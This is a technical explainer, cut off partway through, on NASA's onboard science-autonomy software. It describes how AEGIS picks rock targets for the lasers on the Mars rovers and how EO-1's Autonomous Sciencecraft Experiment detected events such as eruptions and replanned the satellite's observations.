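# Onboard software that picks its own science targets on Mars rovers and satellites

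## Why spacecraft pick some of their own observation targets

Science autonomy means letting software on board a spacecraft decide which measurements to make, or which finished measurements to send to Earth. NASA has used it mainly on three Mars rovers and on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), a satellite it launched in 2000 and retired in 2017. On the rovers, a program called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) has searched pictures of the terrain for rocks and aimed a camera or a laser at the ones that best fit a description from the scientists. On EO-1, the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE) searched new images for eruptions, floods and changes in ice, and adjusted the satellite's observing plan based on what it found.

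Francis and Estlin (2018), in *Automating Science on Mars*, distinguish science autonomy from autonomy in navigation and in managing onboard systems. Both work on AEGIS at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the centre in California that manages the rovers for NASA. A rover uses navigation autonomy to steer round a boulder on the way to a goal that people have set, and science autonomy to decide whether the boulder is worth measuring. Rovers have plenty of the other sorts of autonomy. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars*, report that the rover's self-driving system evaluated 88% of the 17.7 kilometres it covered in its first Martian year.

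People still make many of these decisions. Scientists still chose most of the Curiosity rover's laser targets nearly four years into its mission, when the rover had just started using the AEGIS software, according to JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own*. AEGIS chose targets when the usual process left the rover without any.

### The hours after a drive

Controllers normally send commands to a Mars rover once per sol, the Martian day of about 24 hours and 40 minutes. In *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance*, Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2024) attribute this schedule to the long signal travel time and the planet's rotation, with commands sent early in the sol, when Earth is in the sky at the landing site. To write each set of commands, called an uplink plan, the team picks targets in images the rover has already sent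 and works out where to point the instruments. Engineers call this cycle "ground in the loop".

In a typical plan, the rover measures targets that the team has picked from earlier images, drives, and then does whatever science it can at the new stop. Francis and Estlin explain that images of the new stop reach Earth only shortly before planning for the next sol begins. The rover may have arrived several hours before it can receive new instructions, according to JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). During those hours it often has usable light and power, but nobody on Earth has seen its new surroundings.

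Curiosity's images sometimes arrive too late for the next day's planning. The rover can transmit directly to Earth for only a few hours a day because doing so drains its power, and otherwise it passes data to Mars orbiters (Government Executive, 2017). Teams also write plans that span several sols (Martian days). *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* (Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a three-sol plan with a drive on the first sol. With no new contact in between, the older rover Opportunity could make only untargeted observations on the second and third sols.

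A team can keep the rover where it is until the images come down and the new commands go up, but this leaves less time for driving. *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2014) was written when Curiosity was partway through an eight-kilometre drive towards Mount Sharp and could make only very limited stops for science. If the team drives on instead, it may never examine the ground the rover has crossed. The Opportunity team faced that loss on a 19-kilometre journey to Endeavour crater. The problem was growing because the distance rovers could drive had increased faster than the amount of data they could send home.

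### What a rover can do without a target

A rover can do some work without choosing a target, such as taking a wide panorama after a drive, photographing the sun or sky for atmospheric studies, or running its onboard chemistry laboratory. Opportunity's navigation camera had a 45-degree field of view, so its frame was about two and a half metres across at a distance of three metres. A rock anywhere near the expected direction would be in the frame, and scientists could pick it out later.

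Scientists cannot pick the target afterwards when an instrument measures only one tiny spot. ChemCam, on Curiosity's mast, fires a laser at rock or soil up to seven metres away and analyses the light from the resulting plasma to identify the elements in the material, a technique called laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy (LIBS). The beam is 0.35 to 0.55 millimetres wide. The team usually fires it at a short line or grid of points, called a LIBS raster, and takes close-up pictures through the same telescope before and after.

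SuperCam, ChemCam's successor on Perseverance, adds a microphone and further kinds of spectroscopy, which give information about minerals as well as elements. Each of its laser points covers one to two millimetres, and a whole raster may span only a few centimetres.

If a rover points either instrument in roughly the right direction, it will probably get a spectrum, but quite possibly of the sand beside the rock. If the focus is wrong, it may not get a spectrum at all. SuperCam can focus itself, but it needs a reasonable first estimate of the distance, which the team normally gets from stereo images. Those images must be taken after the last drive, because every drive changes the direction and distance of everything around the rover.

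Even when scientists have correctly identified a target in a good image, the rover's laser can miss it. According to JPL's AEGIS project page, the mast's pointing is usually uncertain by about two milliradians because of factors such as motor slack, temperature and settling of the rover. That is an error of about six millimetres at a distance of three metres, and many of the calcium sulphate veins that interest Curiosity's scientists are less than five millimetres wide. AEGIS has a separate mode, called pointing refinement, that corrects the aim at a small feature the team has already chosen.

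Before AEGIS arrived, Curiosity's team used blind targeting in the hours after a drive. The plan told the rover to fire ChemCam at a fixed position relative to itself, whatever lay there. Francis, Estlin and colleagues describe the practice as productive in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*, though the team could not choose what the laser would hit. Raymond Francis, the lead system engineer for AEGIS on Curiosity, roughly estimated in a 2017 interview with JPL's press office that "half the time it would just hit soil". Soil measurements had some use, but the scientists cared more about rock.

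Blind targeting is also the fair comparison for AEGIS, because no geologist has seen a fresh image when AEGIS chooses its targets. A geologist who had seen one would presumably choose better than either method.

### The same problem in Earth orbit

EO-1's operators knew roughly what lay beneath their satellite, but they had too few images and needed days to act on the ones they had. NASA built the satellite to test new imaging instruments and put it into orbit at an altitude of 705 kilometres. ASE used data from Hyperion, an instrument that records 220 bands of visible and infrared light. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) gives the size of a typical Hyperion image as 7.5 by 42 kilometres, with a resolution of 30 metres. EO-1 also carried a second camera, the Advanced Land Imager, but the onboard software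 had no access to its data.

Rabideau, Chien and colleagues (2004), in *Mission Operations with Autonomy*, set out how the mission ran before ASE took over. Many targets came into view on each orbit of roughly 90 minutes, and the satellite could photograph one or two of them. Its recorder held about nine scenes, so operators had to book a high-speed ground contact about every other orbit to keep it from filling up. (Accounts of the data volume do not agree. Rabideau and colleagues put a scene at about 5 gigabits, while Sherwood, Chien and colleagues (2006), in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*, give 13 to 48 gigabits, which is hard to square with nine scenes on a 45-gigabit recorder. Storage was tight on either reckoning.)

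Several physical limits kept the number of images low. The satellite needed time to turn from one target to the next and steady itself. Its instruments had to warm up before taking an image, and they overheated after taking too many in a row. *Timeline-Based Space Operations Scheduling with External Constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2010) lists these limits along with storage and the fixed times of ground contacts. Operators still reached about 100 scenes a week by 2004, against a pre-launch goal of seven. But a hundred Hyperion images cover only about 31,500 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium, so the instrument missed nearly all of the planet in any given week.

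The delay did more harm when something was happening on the ground. Rabideau and colleagues give the example of an image that showed a forest fire. The data first waited on board for the next high-speed contact, then often spent several days on tape until someone delivered it by hand from the ground station. Scientists analysed it and could ask for a repeat image at the next weekly planning meeting. If that meeting had already taken place, they had to negotiate with the operations team, which would rework the schedule by hand. If the day's commands were already on board, the change was usually not worth the risk.

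The satellite's ground track repeated every 16 days, and in that time it passed over a given site in daylight at least five times from nearly the same angle, or about once every three days. It could easily miss a chance to photograph the fire again before anyone had seen the first picture. An eruption can also die down, a flood recede or lake ice break up within a few days.

Having the satellite check its images first removes most of that delay. It also reduces unnecessary transmission, the reason JPL lists first on its ASE project page. A satellite with limited contact time uses it better by sending an image of fresh lava than one full of cloud.

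### What limits the software's choices

Both programs choose targets using criteria that people on the ground set beforehand. For AEGIS, the science team specifies visual properties. It might ask for large, bright or round rocks, and it can change the request with each uplink plan. For ASE, scientists supplied a list of sites to watch and wrote or trained the detectors that looked for lava, water, ice and cloud. An obvious risk is that the software misapplies the criteria. A less obvious one is that it applies them correctly but passes over something a scientist would have wanted and had not thought to describe.

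The software can act on its choices only in a few permitted ways, which limits the harm a poor choice can do. After AEGIS ranks the rocks, it can point the instrument and take a measurement with settings the team has already fixed. ASE could schedule another image of the same place, move to a different target, or decide whether to send, summarise or delete the data it had just collected. A laser shot into sand wastes some time and energy, but deleting an image loses it.

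People also review the data that comes back. On Mars, this review is fairly complete for AEGIS's measurements because they return to Earth with the rest of the rover's results, sometimes early enough to guide the next sol's choice of targets. Reviewers cannot undo a measurement, but they can change the criteria for the next one. Review was weaker on EO-1 when ASE discarded data. In the volcano-monitoring scenario that Chien, Sherwood and colleagues describe, the satellite does not send down an image in which the software finds no activity. If the software missed a faint eruption, reviewers might therefore have no evidence of the mistake.

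### First uses

ASE flew first and took over in stages. In October 2003 it acquired a calibration image and sent it to Earth on its own, and in January and February 2004 it did the same with science images. In April 2004 it began to analyse images on board and trigger follow-up observations, so for the first time the content of an image determined what the satellite did next. This is why some accounts date ASE to 2003 and others to 2004. JPL's team declared the technology fully validated in May 2004, and by 2006 ASE had become the satellite's primary planning and control system.

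JPL uploaded AEGIS to Opportunity in December 2009, and in 2010 it began selecting targets for the rover's panoramic camera. Curiosity received its version in October 2015, and after several months of checks the science team began using it routinely with the ChemCam instrument in May 2016. Perseverance followed in 2022. Francis and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on SuperCam, date the operations team's first use to 24 May 2022 (sol 449) and count a run on sol 442 as the last test, while JPL's project page lists the sol 442 run as the first use. A version with adjustable settings entered service on Perseverance in February 2023. AEGIS was still in use on both Curiosity and Perseverance in May 2026.

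### Who produced the evidence

The evidence on these systems consists of design papers, test reports, operating records, case reports of what scientists did with the data, and experiments on stored images. Nearly all of it comes from JPL and its partners on the same missions, often from the same few people. Francis, Estlin and Daniel Gaines, for example, helped build AEGIS and also wrote about its results. The people who build a system are best placed to count its runs, but they also have an interest in its results looking useful. Sherwood and colleagues said openly that they involved and funded several scientists in ASE from the start, partly because they expected those scientists to promote the software to their peers.

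## The design of AEGIS, from image to laser shot

AEGIS takes a picture, outlines the objects in it that look like rocks, measures each outline, discards the unsuitable ones, ranks the rest and aims an instrument at the highest-ranked one. Its developers' papers on the Opportunity and Curiosity versions describe these steps, and the Perseverance version follows the same sequence.

### The source image

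When the rover team writes the uplink plan, it sets the direction and resolution of the source image, the picture that AEGIS will search. The image normally comes from the navigation cameras on the rover's mast. *Using a Multicore Processor for Rover Autonomous Science* (Bornstein, Estlin and colleagues, 2011) reports that Opportunity's navigation cameras took about 30 seconds to produce each greyscale image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Curiosity and Perseverance take a stereo pair, which AEGIS can also use to work out how far away each rock is.

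AEGIS can only pick rocks within the frame, and a badly lit frame may contain no usable targets. Francis and colleagues describe one such case on Perseverance. The rover had chosen its own path on a drive and stopped on a slope, with the camera facing west and tilted up far enough for the sun to be in view. AEGIS found very few targets and rejected all of them because their distance estimates were unreliable. For the rest of that series of drives, the team aimed the camera for the source image so that it would usually face away from the west.

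The team can also limit the search to rectangular parts of the image. This helps when they expect the rover's arm or wheel tracks to be in view, since the software could mistake their edges for a rock's.

### How Rockster outlines a rock

A program called Rockster, short for Rock Segmentation Through Edge Regrouping, finds rocks by looking for closed outlines in a greyscale image. On Mars, closed outlines usually belong to rocks, although small craters have them too.

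Rockster first smooths the image, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of the 5-by-5 block around it. This removes many of the tiny edges that grains and camera noise produce. Rockster then calculates the intensity gradient, which is how sharply the brightness changes from one pixel to the next, horizontally and vertically. The gradient is high where a pale rock meets dark sand and close to zero in the middle of an evenly lit surface.

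The high gradient values along a rock's edge form a ridge several pixels wide. Rockster keeps only the crest of the ridge and links the crest pixels into lines. A line can start only where the gradient exceeds the higher of two thresholds, but it can continue through connected pixels that exceed only the lower one. Up to this point the method closely resembles the Canny edge detector, a standard technique from 1986.

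Bornstein and colleagues give several reasons why these lines are not yet usable as rock outlines. The horizon produces a long line, and texture in the rocks and ground produces many short ones. The software may follow the wrong branch where several lines meet. The line also breaks off where a rock is about as bright as the ground behind it, which leaves the outline open.

Rockster therefore cuts the lines into low-curvature fragments, which are straight or only gently bent. NASA Tech Briefs' *Multicore ROCKSTER* (2015) adds that Rockster looks for T-junctions the edge detector missed, where one edge runs into the side of another, and cuts there too. It then fills gaps by joining fragments whose ends lie within a set distance of each other.

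The last stage is background flooding, which works like pouring water into the picture from its sides. The water spreads everywhere except across edge fragments, so any area they completely enclose stays dry. Rockster removes stray specks from the resulting map of wet and dry pixels, then traces a line around each dry area and treats each outline as a rock.

One remaining gap is enough to let the water in and lose the rock, so the gap-filling distance must be long enough to close the gaps around real rocks. But if it is too long, Rockster may join bits of unrelated gravel into a rock that does not exist.

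Francis and Estlin say that JPL originally built Rockster to find loose rocks, called float rocks, on sand or gravel. Outcrop, which is rock still in place, is harder to find because patches of soil cover parts of it and break up its edges. Gap-filling rejoins many of the pieces. A detector that looked for objects sticking up from the ground would also work poorly on outcrop, which often lies flush with the surrounding surface.

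### Why Rockster misses rocks on purpose

The AEGIS team usually runs Rockster in a mode that reduces false detections but finds fewer of the rocks in the image. AEGIS needs only a handful of good targets, and every bad one wastes a measurement. A program that counted rocks to study their distribution would need to find most of them. The drawback is that AEGIS can't rank a rock that Rockster misses, so it might pass over the best rock in the scene, whatever the ranking preferences are.

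An early test shows why the tuning was necessary. Thompson and Castaño (2007), in *Performance Comparison of Rock Detection Algorithms for Autonomous Planetary Geology*, compared seven detectors, partly on 13 navigation-camera images from the Spirit rover in which people had marked more than 13,000 rocks. Rockster found the largest share of those rocks, but its results varied considerably between images. When the detectors had to pick a point that lay on a rock, 60–70% accuracy was routine, and Rockfinder, another edge-based program, was right more than 90% of the time. Thompson and Castaño thought this test might be unfair to Rockster, because a filter on size or shape could remove many of its bad detections. AEGIS later used such filters. The whole comparison predates the flight version and its settings, so its percentages do not apply to the rovers.

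The runs on Opportunity give a better idea of how the flight version behaved. Estlin and colleagues list the first sixteen, each of which returned the positions of up to ten top-ranked targets. The team classified 97 of these targets as rock and 20 as something else. Nineteen of the 20 errors came from three images that showed mainly soil. In one, Rockster had outlined compressed soil in the rover's tracks. In another, cables on the rover's deck extended slightly beyond the area that the software had masked out. In the third, the team had allowed very small targets, and AEGIS put a false one near the horizon at the top of its list. AEGIS correctly found no targets in two other soil images.

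So Rockster mostly failed in scenes with few rocks. Sixteen runs is a small sample, and the team later adjusted the settings to prevent the same mistakes, but the pattern makes sense given how an edge finder works. It picks out the strongest closed outlines in a scene, which are likely to be rocks if there are many and must be something else if there are none.

### What AEGIS measures

For each outline, AEGIS calculates a set of numbers called features. Each feature is a proxy for something a geologist would want to know, but it can be misleading.

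| Feature | What it stands in for | Where it misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean brightness of the pixels | How reflective the surface is, which gives a clue to its minerals | A pale rock in shadow comes out dark, and the sun's angle changes the value |
| Variance of brightness | Surface texture, roughly | A shadow across part of a smooth rock raises it |
| Area in pixels | Size | A rock twice as far away covers about a quarter as many pixels |
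| Radius of the largest circle that fits inside the outline | Size, and room for the laser points | It is small for a long, thin rock, however large the rock is |
| Axes and eccentricity of the best-fitting ellipse | Size and elongation | A round, flat slab looks elongated from a low angle |
| Ruggedness (perimeter squared, divided by area) | How jagged the outline is | A smooth but elongated rock also scores high |
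| Distance from the rover | Whether the laser can reach the rock | It is only as good as the stereo match between the two images |

The warning about brightness comes from Estlin and colleagues. Most of the other weaknesses follow from geometry. Ruggedness, for example, is the squared perimeter divided by the area, which cancels out size, so a pebble and a boulder of the same shape get the same value. A circle scores about 12.6 and a square 16, but a rectangle four times as long as it is wide scores 25 even though its sides are straight. A high value may therefore mean a ragged rock or just a long one.

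According to Estlin and colleagues, brightness has helped to separate shaded rocks that stick up out of the sediment from flat outcrop, which generally looks brighter in the images. Some of that difference comes from the lighting rather than the minerals, but brightness still separates the two kinds of rock, at least while the light stays similar.

Opportunity had no distance information at this stage, so its version of AEGIS could measure only how large a rock appeared in the picture. Curiosity's version uses stereo data to estimate true size. It also records each target's direction and position so the team can favour or exclude part of the scene.

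All these features describe a rock's appearance or location. They don't include colour, layering or the chemistry that scientists want from the laser. AEGIS developed from OASIS (Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System), an earlier JPL research system used to experiment with colour, layering and more detailed measures of texture. Estlin and colleagues named all three as possible extensions when they wrote about Opportunity.

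### Filters and ranking

AEGIS next filters out any target with a feature above or below a set limit. On Curiosity, a typical filter removes rocks beyond the laser's seven-metre range. Others remove targets that are too small to hold a line of laser points or have a poor distance estimate. AEGIS also excludes targets on the rover or too close to the sun.

In the pictures of AEGIS's results that NASA's *A.I. laser targeting* explains, blue outlines mark the targets the software rejected and red outlines mark those it kept. The top-ranked target is shaded green and the second orange.

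AEGIS ranks the survivors by a target signature, which is the set of features the scientists care about and the weight they give to each. The score of a target is a weighted sum:

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one feature. Its α is +1 if the team prefers high values and −1 if it prefers low ones. Its β, from 0 to 1, sets how much the feature counts. AEGIS picks the target with the highest f.

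Suppose the scientists want bright rocks and, preferably, large ones. They give brightness a weight of 1 and size a weight of 0.5, both positive. Three rocks are in view. Their brightness and size values are invented for this example and use a scale from 0 to 1, so that adding the two makes sense.

| Rock | Brightness | Size | Distance | Score if the team prefers bright | Score if the team prefers dark |
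| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 m | 1.10 | −0.50 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 m | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 m | removed (would be 1.35) | removed (would be −0.45) |

Rock A scores 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 and wins. Rock C would have scored higher, but the seven-metre filter removes it before the ranking. If the scientists change only the sign on brightness, to prefer dark rocks, Rock B wins with −0.3 + 0.45 = 0.15. The image, rocks and software are the same in both cases, and the winner changes because AEGIS applies the preference the scientists chose.

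*Space AI* (2025), a survey of AI in space, calls this arrangement "conservative autonomy", in which the software chooses targets or adjusts measurements within limits that people have already approved. Another survey, *AI for Science in Space* (2026), similarly argues that a target profile makes the first choice manageable, while scientists still decide whether a familiar rock or an unexpected result deserves a closer look.

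The formula also limits what scientists can ask for. Because each feature only adds to or subtracts from the total, the ranking always favours the extremes: the brightest, the largest, the roundest. A team that wanted medium-sized rocks would have to remove the small and the large ones with filters first. A rock can also make up for a poor value on one feature with a high value on another, so a request for "large and bright" may return a very bright rock of modest size. And a sum of this kind does not reward a rock for being unlike its neighbours, which is the idea behind novelty ranking. (Francis and Estlin describe the ranking a little differently, as similarity to an optimum set of values. That may be a loose description of the same sum or refer to a later version.)

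AEGIS also has no minimum score for a target. If only one mediocre rock passes the filters, AEGIS selects it. It returns no target only if Rockster finds nothing, the filters remove everything, or the run hits its time limit. The team therefore has to set the filters to exclude rocks that aren't worth measuring.

### Who sets the preferences, and when

Opportunity's version of AEGIS could use only two features per run. The developers could not add a new command to the rover's software, so they reused the one for detecting dust devils, which had 33 slots for settings. Earlier versions of AEGIS allowed any number of features, and so does Curiosity's. Curiosity's version can also apply several signatures in one run, such as one for bright outcrop and another for dark loose rocks.

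Setting up an AEGIS run on Curiosity takes four to eight commands, not counting the ones that operate the laser, according to *Developing Autonomous Science Technology for the MSL Rover Mission* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2015). To save work, the developers prepared standard combinations of settings for common kinds of terrain. A full combination, covering how to find, filter and rank targets, is called a scene profile.

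The team can change the scene profile with every uplink plan, but on Perseverance it has found that one robust profile can be used for long periods. Planners usually only have to choose where to point the source image and check a few key settings. The default profile favours light-toned outcrop because outcrop is usually paler than the soil around it, but where there is no outcrop, this preference can lead AEGIS to select pale soil.

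The scientists therefore have less immediate control than the formula suggests, because they may have set the preference long before the rover reached the terrain where AEGIS applies it. Using an earlier preference is convenient, and it works as long as brightness still indicates outcrop.

### From the winning rock to the laser

Once AEGIS has outlined a target in an image, it needs a point in space to aim at. On Curiosity, it uses the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the outline. This point is always on the target, as far as possible from the edges. The centroid, the average position of all the target's pixels, would be less safe because on a crescent-shaped rock it can lie on the sand between the arms. Francis and colleagues write that the Perseverance version uses the centroid, although they may be using the word loosely.

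The software then places a coordinate frame on the target, which is a reference point with a known position relative to the rover. Instrument commands can refer to this frame, so the team can write "measure the top target" into the plan before the rover starts its drive. On Opportunity, AEGIS had only the target's pixel position, so it passed this to a separate visual tracking program, which took a stereo pair of images and calculated the distance.

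On Curiosity, the measurement follows immediately. On Perseverance, it can also happen later in the plan, as long as neither the rover nor its arm has moved since. If AEGIS finds no target, it places no frame and the rover skips the measurement.

The rover measures the target as it would one picked by people, usually with a LIBS raster. The team chooses the pattern, the number of points and the number of targets in advance. For Curiosity, the developers expected grids such as three by three on the top three to five targets. AEGIS uses the size of the grid to calculate where to aim the first shot so that the pattern is centred on the rock.

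When Perseverance first fired its laser at AEGIS targets, it shot a line of ten points, as NASA's *Perseverance Now Selects its Own Targets to Zap* reports. The laser typically fires about 300 times per target, which would be 30 shots at each of the ten points. The first version of AEGIS on Perseverance handled one or two targets per run. An upgrade in February 2023 raised the limit to five, according to NASA's *SuperCam Gains New Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with AEGIS Upgrade*. The upgrade also added infrared measurements and let AEGIS pick rocks in front of the rover as well as on its right side.

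### Pointing refinement

In its other mode, AEGIS only corrects the rover's aim at a small feature, such as a vein, that scientists have already picked. Without this mode, the team often had to take a close-up picture, work out the correction on Earth and send new commands, sometimes repeating this over several days until the laser hit the target.

The close-up comes from the Remote Micro-Imager, the camera that shares the laser's telescope. Its field of view is about one degree across, or roughly six centimetres at three metres. The rover points the telescope where the team instructed and takes a picture. AEGIS runs Rockster on the picture, ranks what it finds by the criteria for that run (often "bright veins") and shifts the aim to centre the laser points on the top-ranked feature. Francis and colleagues report that this adds 90 to 100 seconds.

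The software has a much narrower choice here than after a drive, because it can pick only features inside a scientist-selected circle a few centimetres wide. It cannot correct the first aim if that aim is so far off that the vein is outside the picture.

The two modes can also run one after the other. AEGIS finds the best rock in a navigation-camera image, points the telescope at it, takes a close-up and then looks for the best small feature, such as a vein, in that image. No person has seen the rock or the feature before the laser fires, and AEGIS makes both choices using settings sent from Earth.

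### Running on a rover's computer

AEGIS has to share an old, slow processor with the software that keeps the rover running. Curiosity's main processor runs at 133 megahertz, and AEGIS may use less than 16 megabytes of its memory. The design papers make clear that this figure is AEGIS's share of a larger amount, though JPL's project page gives it as the processor's total. Opportunity had a 20-megahertz processor and a limit of 4 megabytes. The original target finder needed 64 megabytes, so the developers had to shrink it to fit that limit.

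A full run on a navigation-camera image takes 150 to 450 seconds on the rovers, and the time grows almost in proportion to the number of targets Rockster finds. Pointing refinement takes about 95 seconds. In the developers' tests, a desktop computer with a 3-gigahertz, four-core processor took less than a second to process a typical image.

These limits affect the design in several places. Smoothing the image removes false edges and also leaves Rockster with fewer edges to process. On Opportunity, the team could set a maximum running time or a deadline, and AEGIS would stop without choosing a target if it ran over. One of the sixteen listed runs ended that way. A short limit protects the rest of the day's plan but risks losing the observation in the scenes with the most to look at.

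The team also has to set aside power, time and storage for the measurement before it knows whether there will be a target. OASIS had included a planning program that could make room for a new observation once the software found a target, but the developers left it out on Opportunity because it needed too much computing power. AEGIS on that rover could therefore use only the slots that people had reserved, even if it found an unusually good rock.

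Perseverance's version loosens some of these constraints, according to JPL's project page. AEGIS can search a picture the rover took earlier, so it no longer needs a new source image for each run. It can keep its target frames while the rover sleeps, so the measurement can wait until the rover wakes up. Postponing the stereo calculation saves about 120 seconds per run. The software can also use hazard camera images to find targets within reach of the rover's arm. The mast can now use camera images and sensors in its joints to correct its pointing to about one milliradian, half the usual uncertainty.

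### TextureCam, the learned alternative

Rockster's developers wrote its rules for finding edges by hand rather than training it on examples of rocks. They adjusted the settings for the first flight version using 246 images from Spirit and Opportunity. In their 2014 paper on Curiosity, Estlin and colleagues proposed adding a second detector, TextureCam, which does learn from examples. People label pixels in training images by type of surface, and the software learns which local patterns of light and dark go with each label. The finished model takes up only a few tens of kilobytes. The plan was to include TextureCam in the upload to Curiosity if space and memory allowed.

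TextureCam uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of simple tests to a pixel, such as whether the difference between two nearby pixels exceeds a threshold, and produces a probability for each type of surface. TextureCam then combines the trees' results. Because it classifies surfaces rather than looking for closed outlines, it could in principle recognise outcrop with broken edges, which is difficult for Rockster to detect.

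However, it had trouble with lighting. In *TextureCam*, Thompson, Abbey and colleagues (2013) tested it on images from the Mojave Desert, where it separated two kinds of basalt from loose ground. They trained separate models for near, middle and far parts of the scene and ignored areas in shadow. In laboratory tests on basalt samples, it performed well when the light came from within about 45 degrees of vertical, as it does around midday, but AEGIS often runs after a drive, when the sun may be lower.

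TextureCam flew on a satellite. *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload EXperiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014) describes its use on IPEX, a cube about ten centimetres on each side that went into Earth orbit in December 2013. TextureCam sorted pixels into clear surface, cloud, haze at the edge of the planet, and outer space. The developers had trained it on four hand-labelled images from a high-altitude balloon. It classified two example images with better than 95% accuracy, in 29 and roughly 49 seconds. As the developers had expected, it failed over dark terrain and in strong sun glare, which they had not designed it to handle.

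Chien and colleagues presented the flight as a step towards using TextureCam on rovers, but there is no sign that it has run on one. The 2015 paper on Curiosity's version lists only Rockster, without explaining the change. In 2018, Francis and Estlin named Rockster as the algorithm on both Opportunity and Curiosity, and in 2024, Francis and colleagues named it for Perseverance.

Computing power may be part of the reason. The IPEX processor ran at 800 megahertz, six times the speed of Curiosity's, and the software saved time by classifying only every tenth pixel in each direction. Even so, a crude estimate based on clock speed alone suggests that the same classification would take three to five minutes on the rover. Using both detectors would then roughly double the length of a typical AEGIS run.

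## The design of the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, from image to next target

AEGIS chooses a rock for a measurement that people have already put in the plan, but ASE had to change the plan itself. It had to find a time when the satellite would pass over the new target, turn the satellite to face it and make room for the data. ASE used three programs. The science algorithms classified the pixels in a new image and checked for an event such as an eruption. CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning) then revised the satellite's plan, and SCL (Spacecraft Command Language) turned the plan into commands. ASE guided EO-1 for more than 12 years, according to SpaceRef's *How AI Captured a Volcano's Changing Lava Lake*.

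| Program | Input | Output | Time scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Science algorithms | Part of a new Hyperion image, in 12 bands | A class for each pixel and, if the result calls for it, a request for another image | About 5 to 50 minutes per classifier |
| CASPER | Requests from the ground or the science algorithms, the state of the satellite, and a table of upcoming passes over each target | A timed list of activities | Tens of minutes |
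| SCL | Activities that are about to start | Individual commands to the satellite's flight software | Seconds |

JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* also describes a three-layer design but divides it differently, into CASPER, SCL and the flight software that EO-1 already had. In this division, the science algorithms are a job that CASPER schedules and SCL starts, rather than a separate layer.

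The difference in time scale is one of the main reasons for having layers. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues explain in *The EO-1 Autonomous Science Agent* that SCL has to react within seconds, so it runs on ready-made scripts and rules. CASPER can take much longer, so it can search for a suitable plan using a general description of what the satellite can do. The layers also let the designers repeat safety checks at each level.

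JPL first wrote ASE for Techsat-21, a radar mission that was later cancelled. When the team moved the software to EO-1, they had to substantially change the targets and the image analysis, but CASPER and SCL stayed basically the same.

### The computer

EO-1 carried two Mongoose M5 processors. Each had 256 megabytes of memory, ran at 12 megahertz and carried out about 8 million instructions per second. One controlled the satellite and the other managed the data recorder. ASE ran on the recorder's processor, partly so that a fault in ASE would not stop the processor controlling the satellite. Chien and colleagues (2005) put ASE's share at about 4 million instructions per second and 128 megabytes of memory. A desktop computer of the time carried out 2,000 to 3,000 million instructions per second.

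The radio link was also slow, carrying commands and software up to the satellite at about 2 kilobits per second. Sherwood, Chien and colleagues estimate in *Realtime Decision Making on EO-1 Using Onboard Science Analysis* that uploading all of ASE uncompressed would have taken more than a week.

When several tasks needed the processor at once, the recorder's own software had the highest priority, followed by SCL and then CASPER. Science analysis came last because it had no fixed deadline. *Onboard Science Product Generation on the Earth Observing One Mission and Beyond* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2009) reports how long the analyses took with about 40% of the processor. The heat detector took 5 minutes and the cloud detector 5 to 10. Flood detection took 30 to 40 minutes, and sorting a scene into snow, water, ice and land took 40 to 50, or about half an orbit.

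### What the software could see

Hyperion wrote each new image to the recorder, and a step called band stripping then copied part of it into memory. Only 12 of the 220 bands fitted within the processing limits. Scientists could choose which 12 and normally reserved six for cloud detection.

The copied area was 256 pixels wide and 1,024 long, or roughly 7.7 by 30 kilometres. The papers give lengths from 42 to 95 kilometres for a typical full image, so the software examined roughly a third to three-quarters of it. The software could not respond to a lava flow in the rest of the image, though scientists would still find it if the full image was sent to Earth.

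The satellite also lacked the computing power to calibrate the data fully. It subtracted a dark image, taken with the instrument covered, but left out later corrections. As a result, the short-wave infrared values were higher than in the finished product scientists normally use. Thresholds based on finished images could therefore have failed in orbit, so for the ice classifiers, the developers processed their training scenes only as far as the satellite would.

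All the classifiers in routine use on EO-1 classified one pixel at a time by its spectrum, meaning its brightness in different bands. They did not use shape, which is nearly all that AEGIS's rock finder uses. They labeled a hot pixel as hot whether it belonged to a lava flow, a vent or a factory. The early papers also list a trainable detector for shapes such as sand dunes and wind streaks, but Chien and colleagues' 2009 account of the classifiers in use does not include it.

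### Heat from lava, as a rule

The heat detector looks for surfaces hotter than about 400 kelvin, or 127 °C. Sunlight reflected from ordinary ground is weaker at 2.28 micrometres than at 1.65, so brightness falls between those two wavelengths. Hot rock gives off its own infrared light, and over the same range that light usually gets stronger. The detector measures the slope. If L(1.65) is a pixel's brightness at 1.65 micrometres, and so on, the slope is:

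G = (L(2.28) − L(1.65)) / (2.28 − 1.65)

A pixel has to pass three tests to be labelled "hot". If it fails any of them, the software applies a similar set of tests for the label "extreme".

| Test | Hot | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The signal is strong enough and not faulty | Brightness between 0.625 and 750 at 1.65, 2.25 and 2.28 µm | Brightness between 0.625 and 750 at 1.25, 1.65 and 2.28 µm |
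| The spectrum has the right shape | G is above 0.13558 | L(2.28) is more than half of L(1.65) |
| There is no isolated spike at 2.28 µm | The average of L(1.65) and L(2.28) is below 1.2 × L(2.25) | The same |

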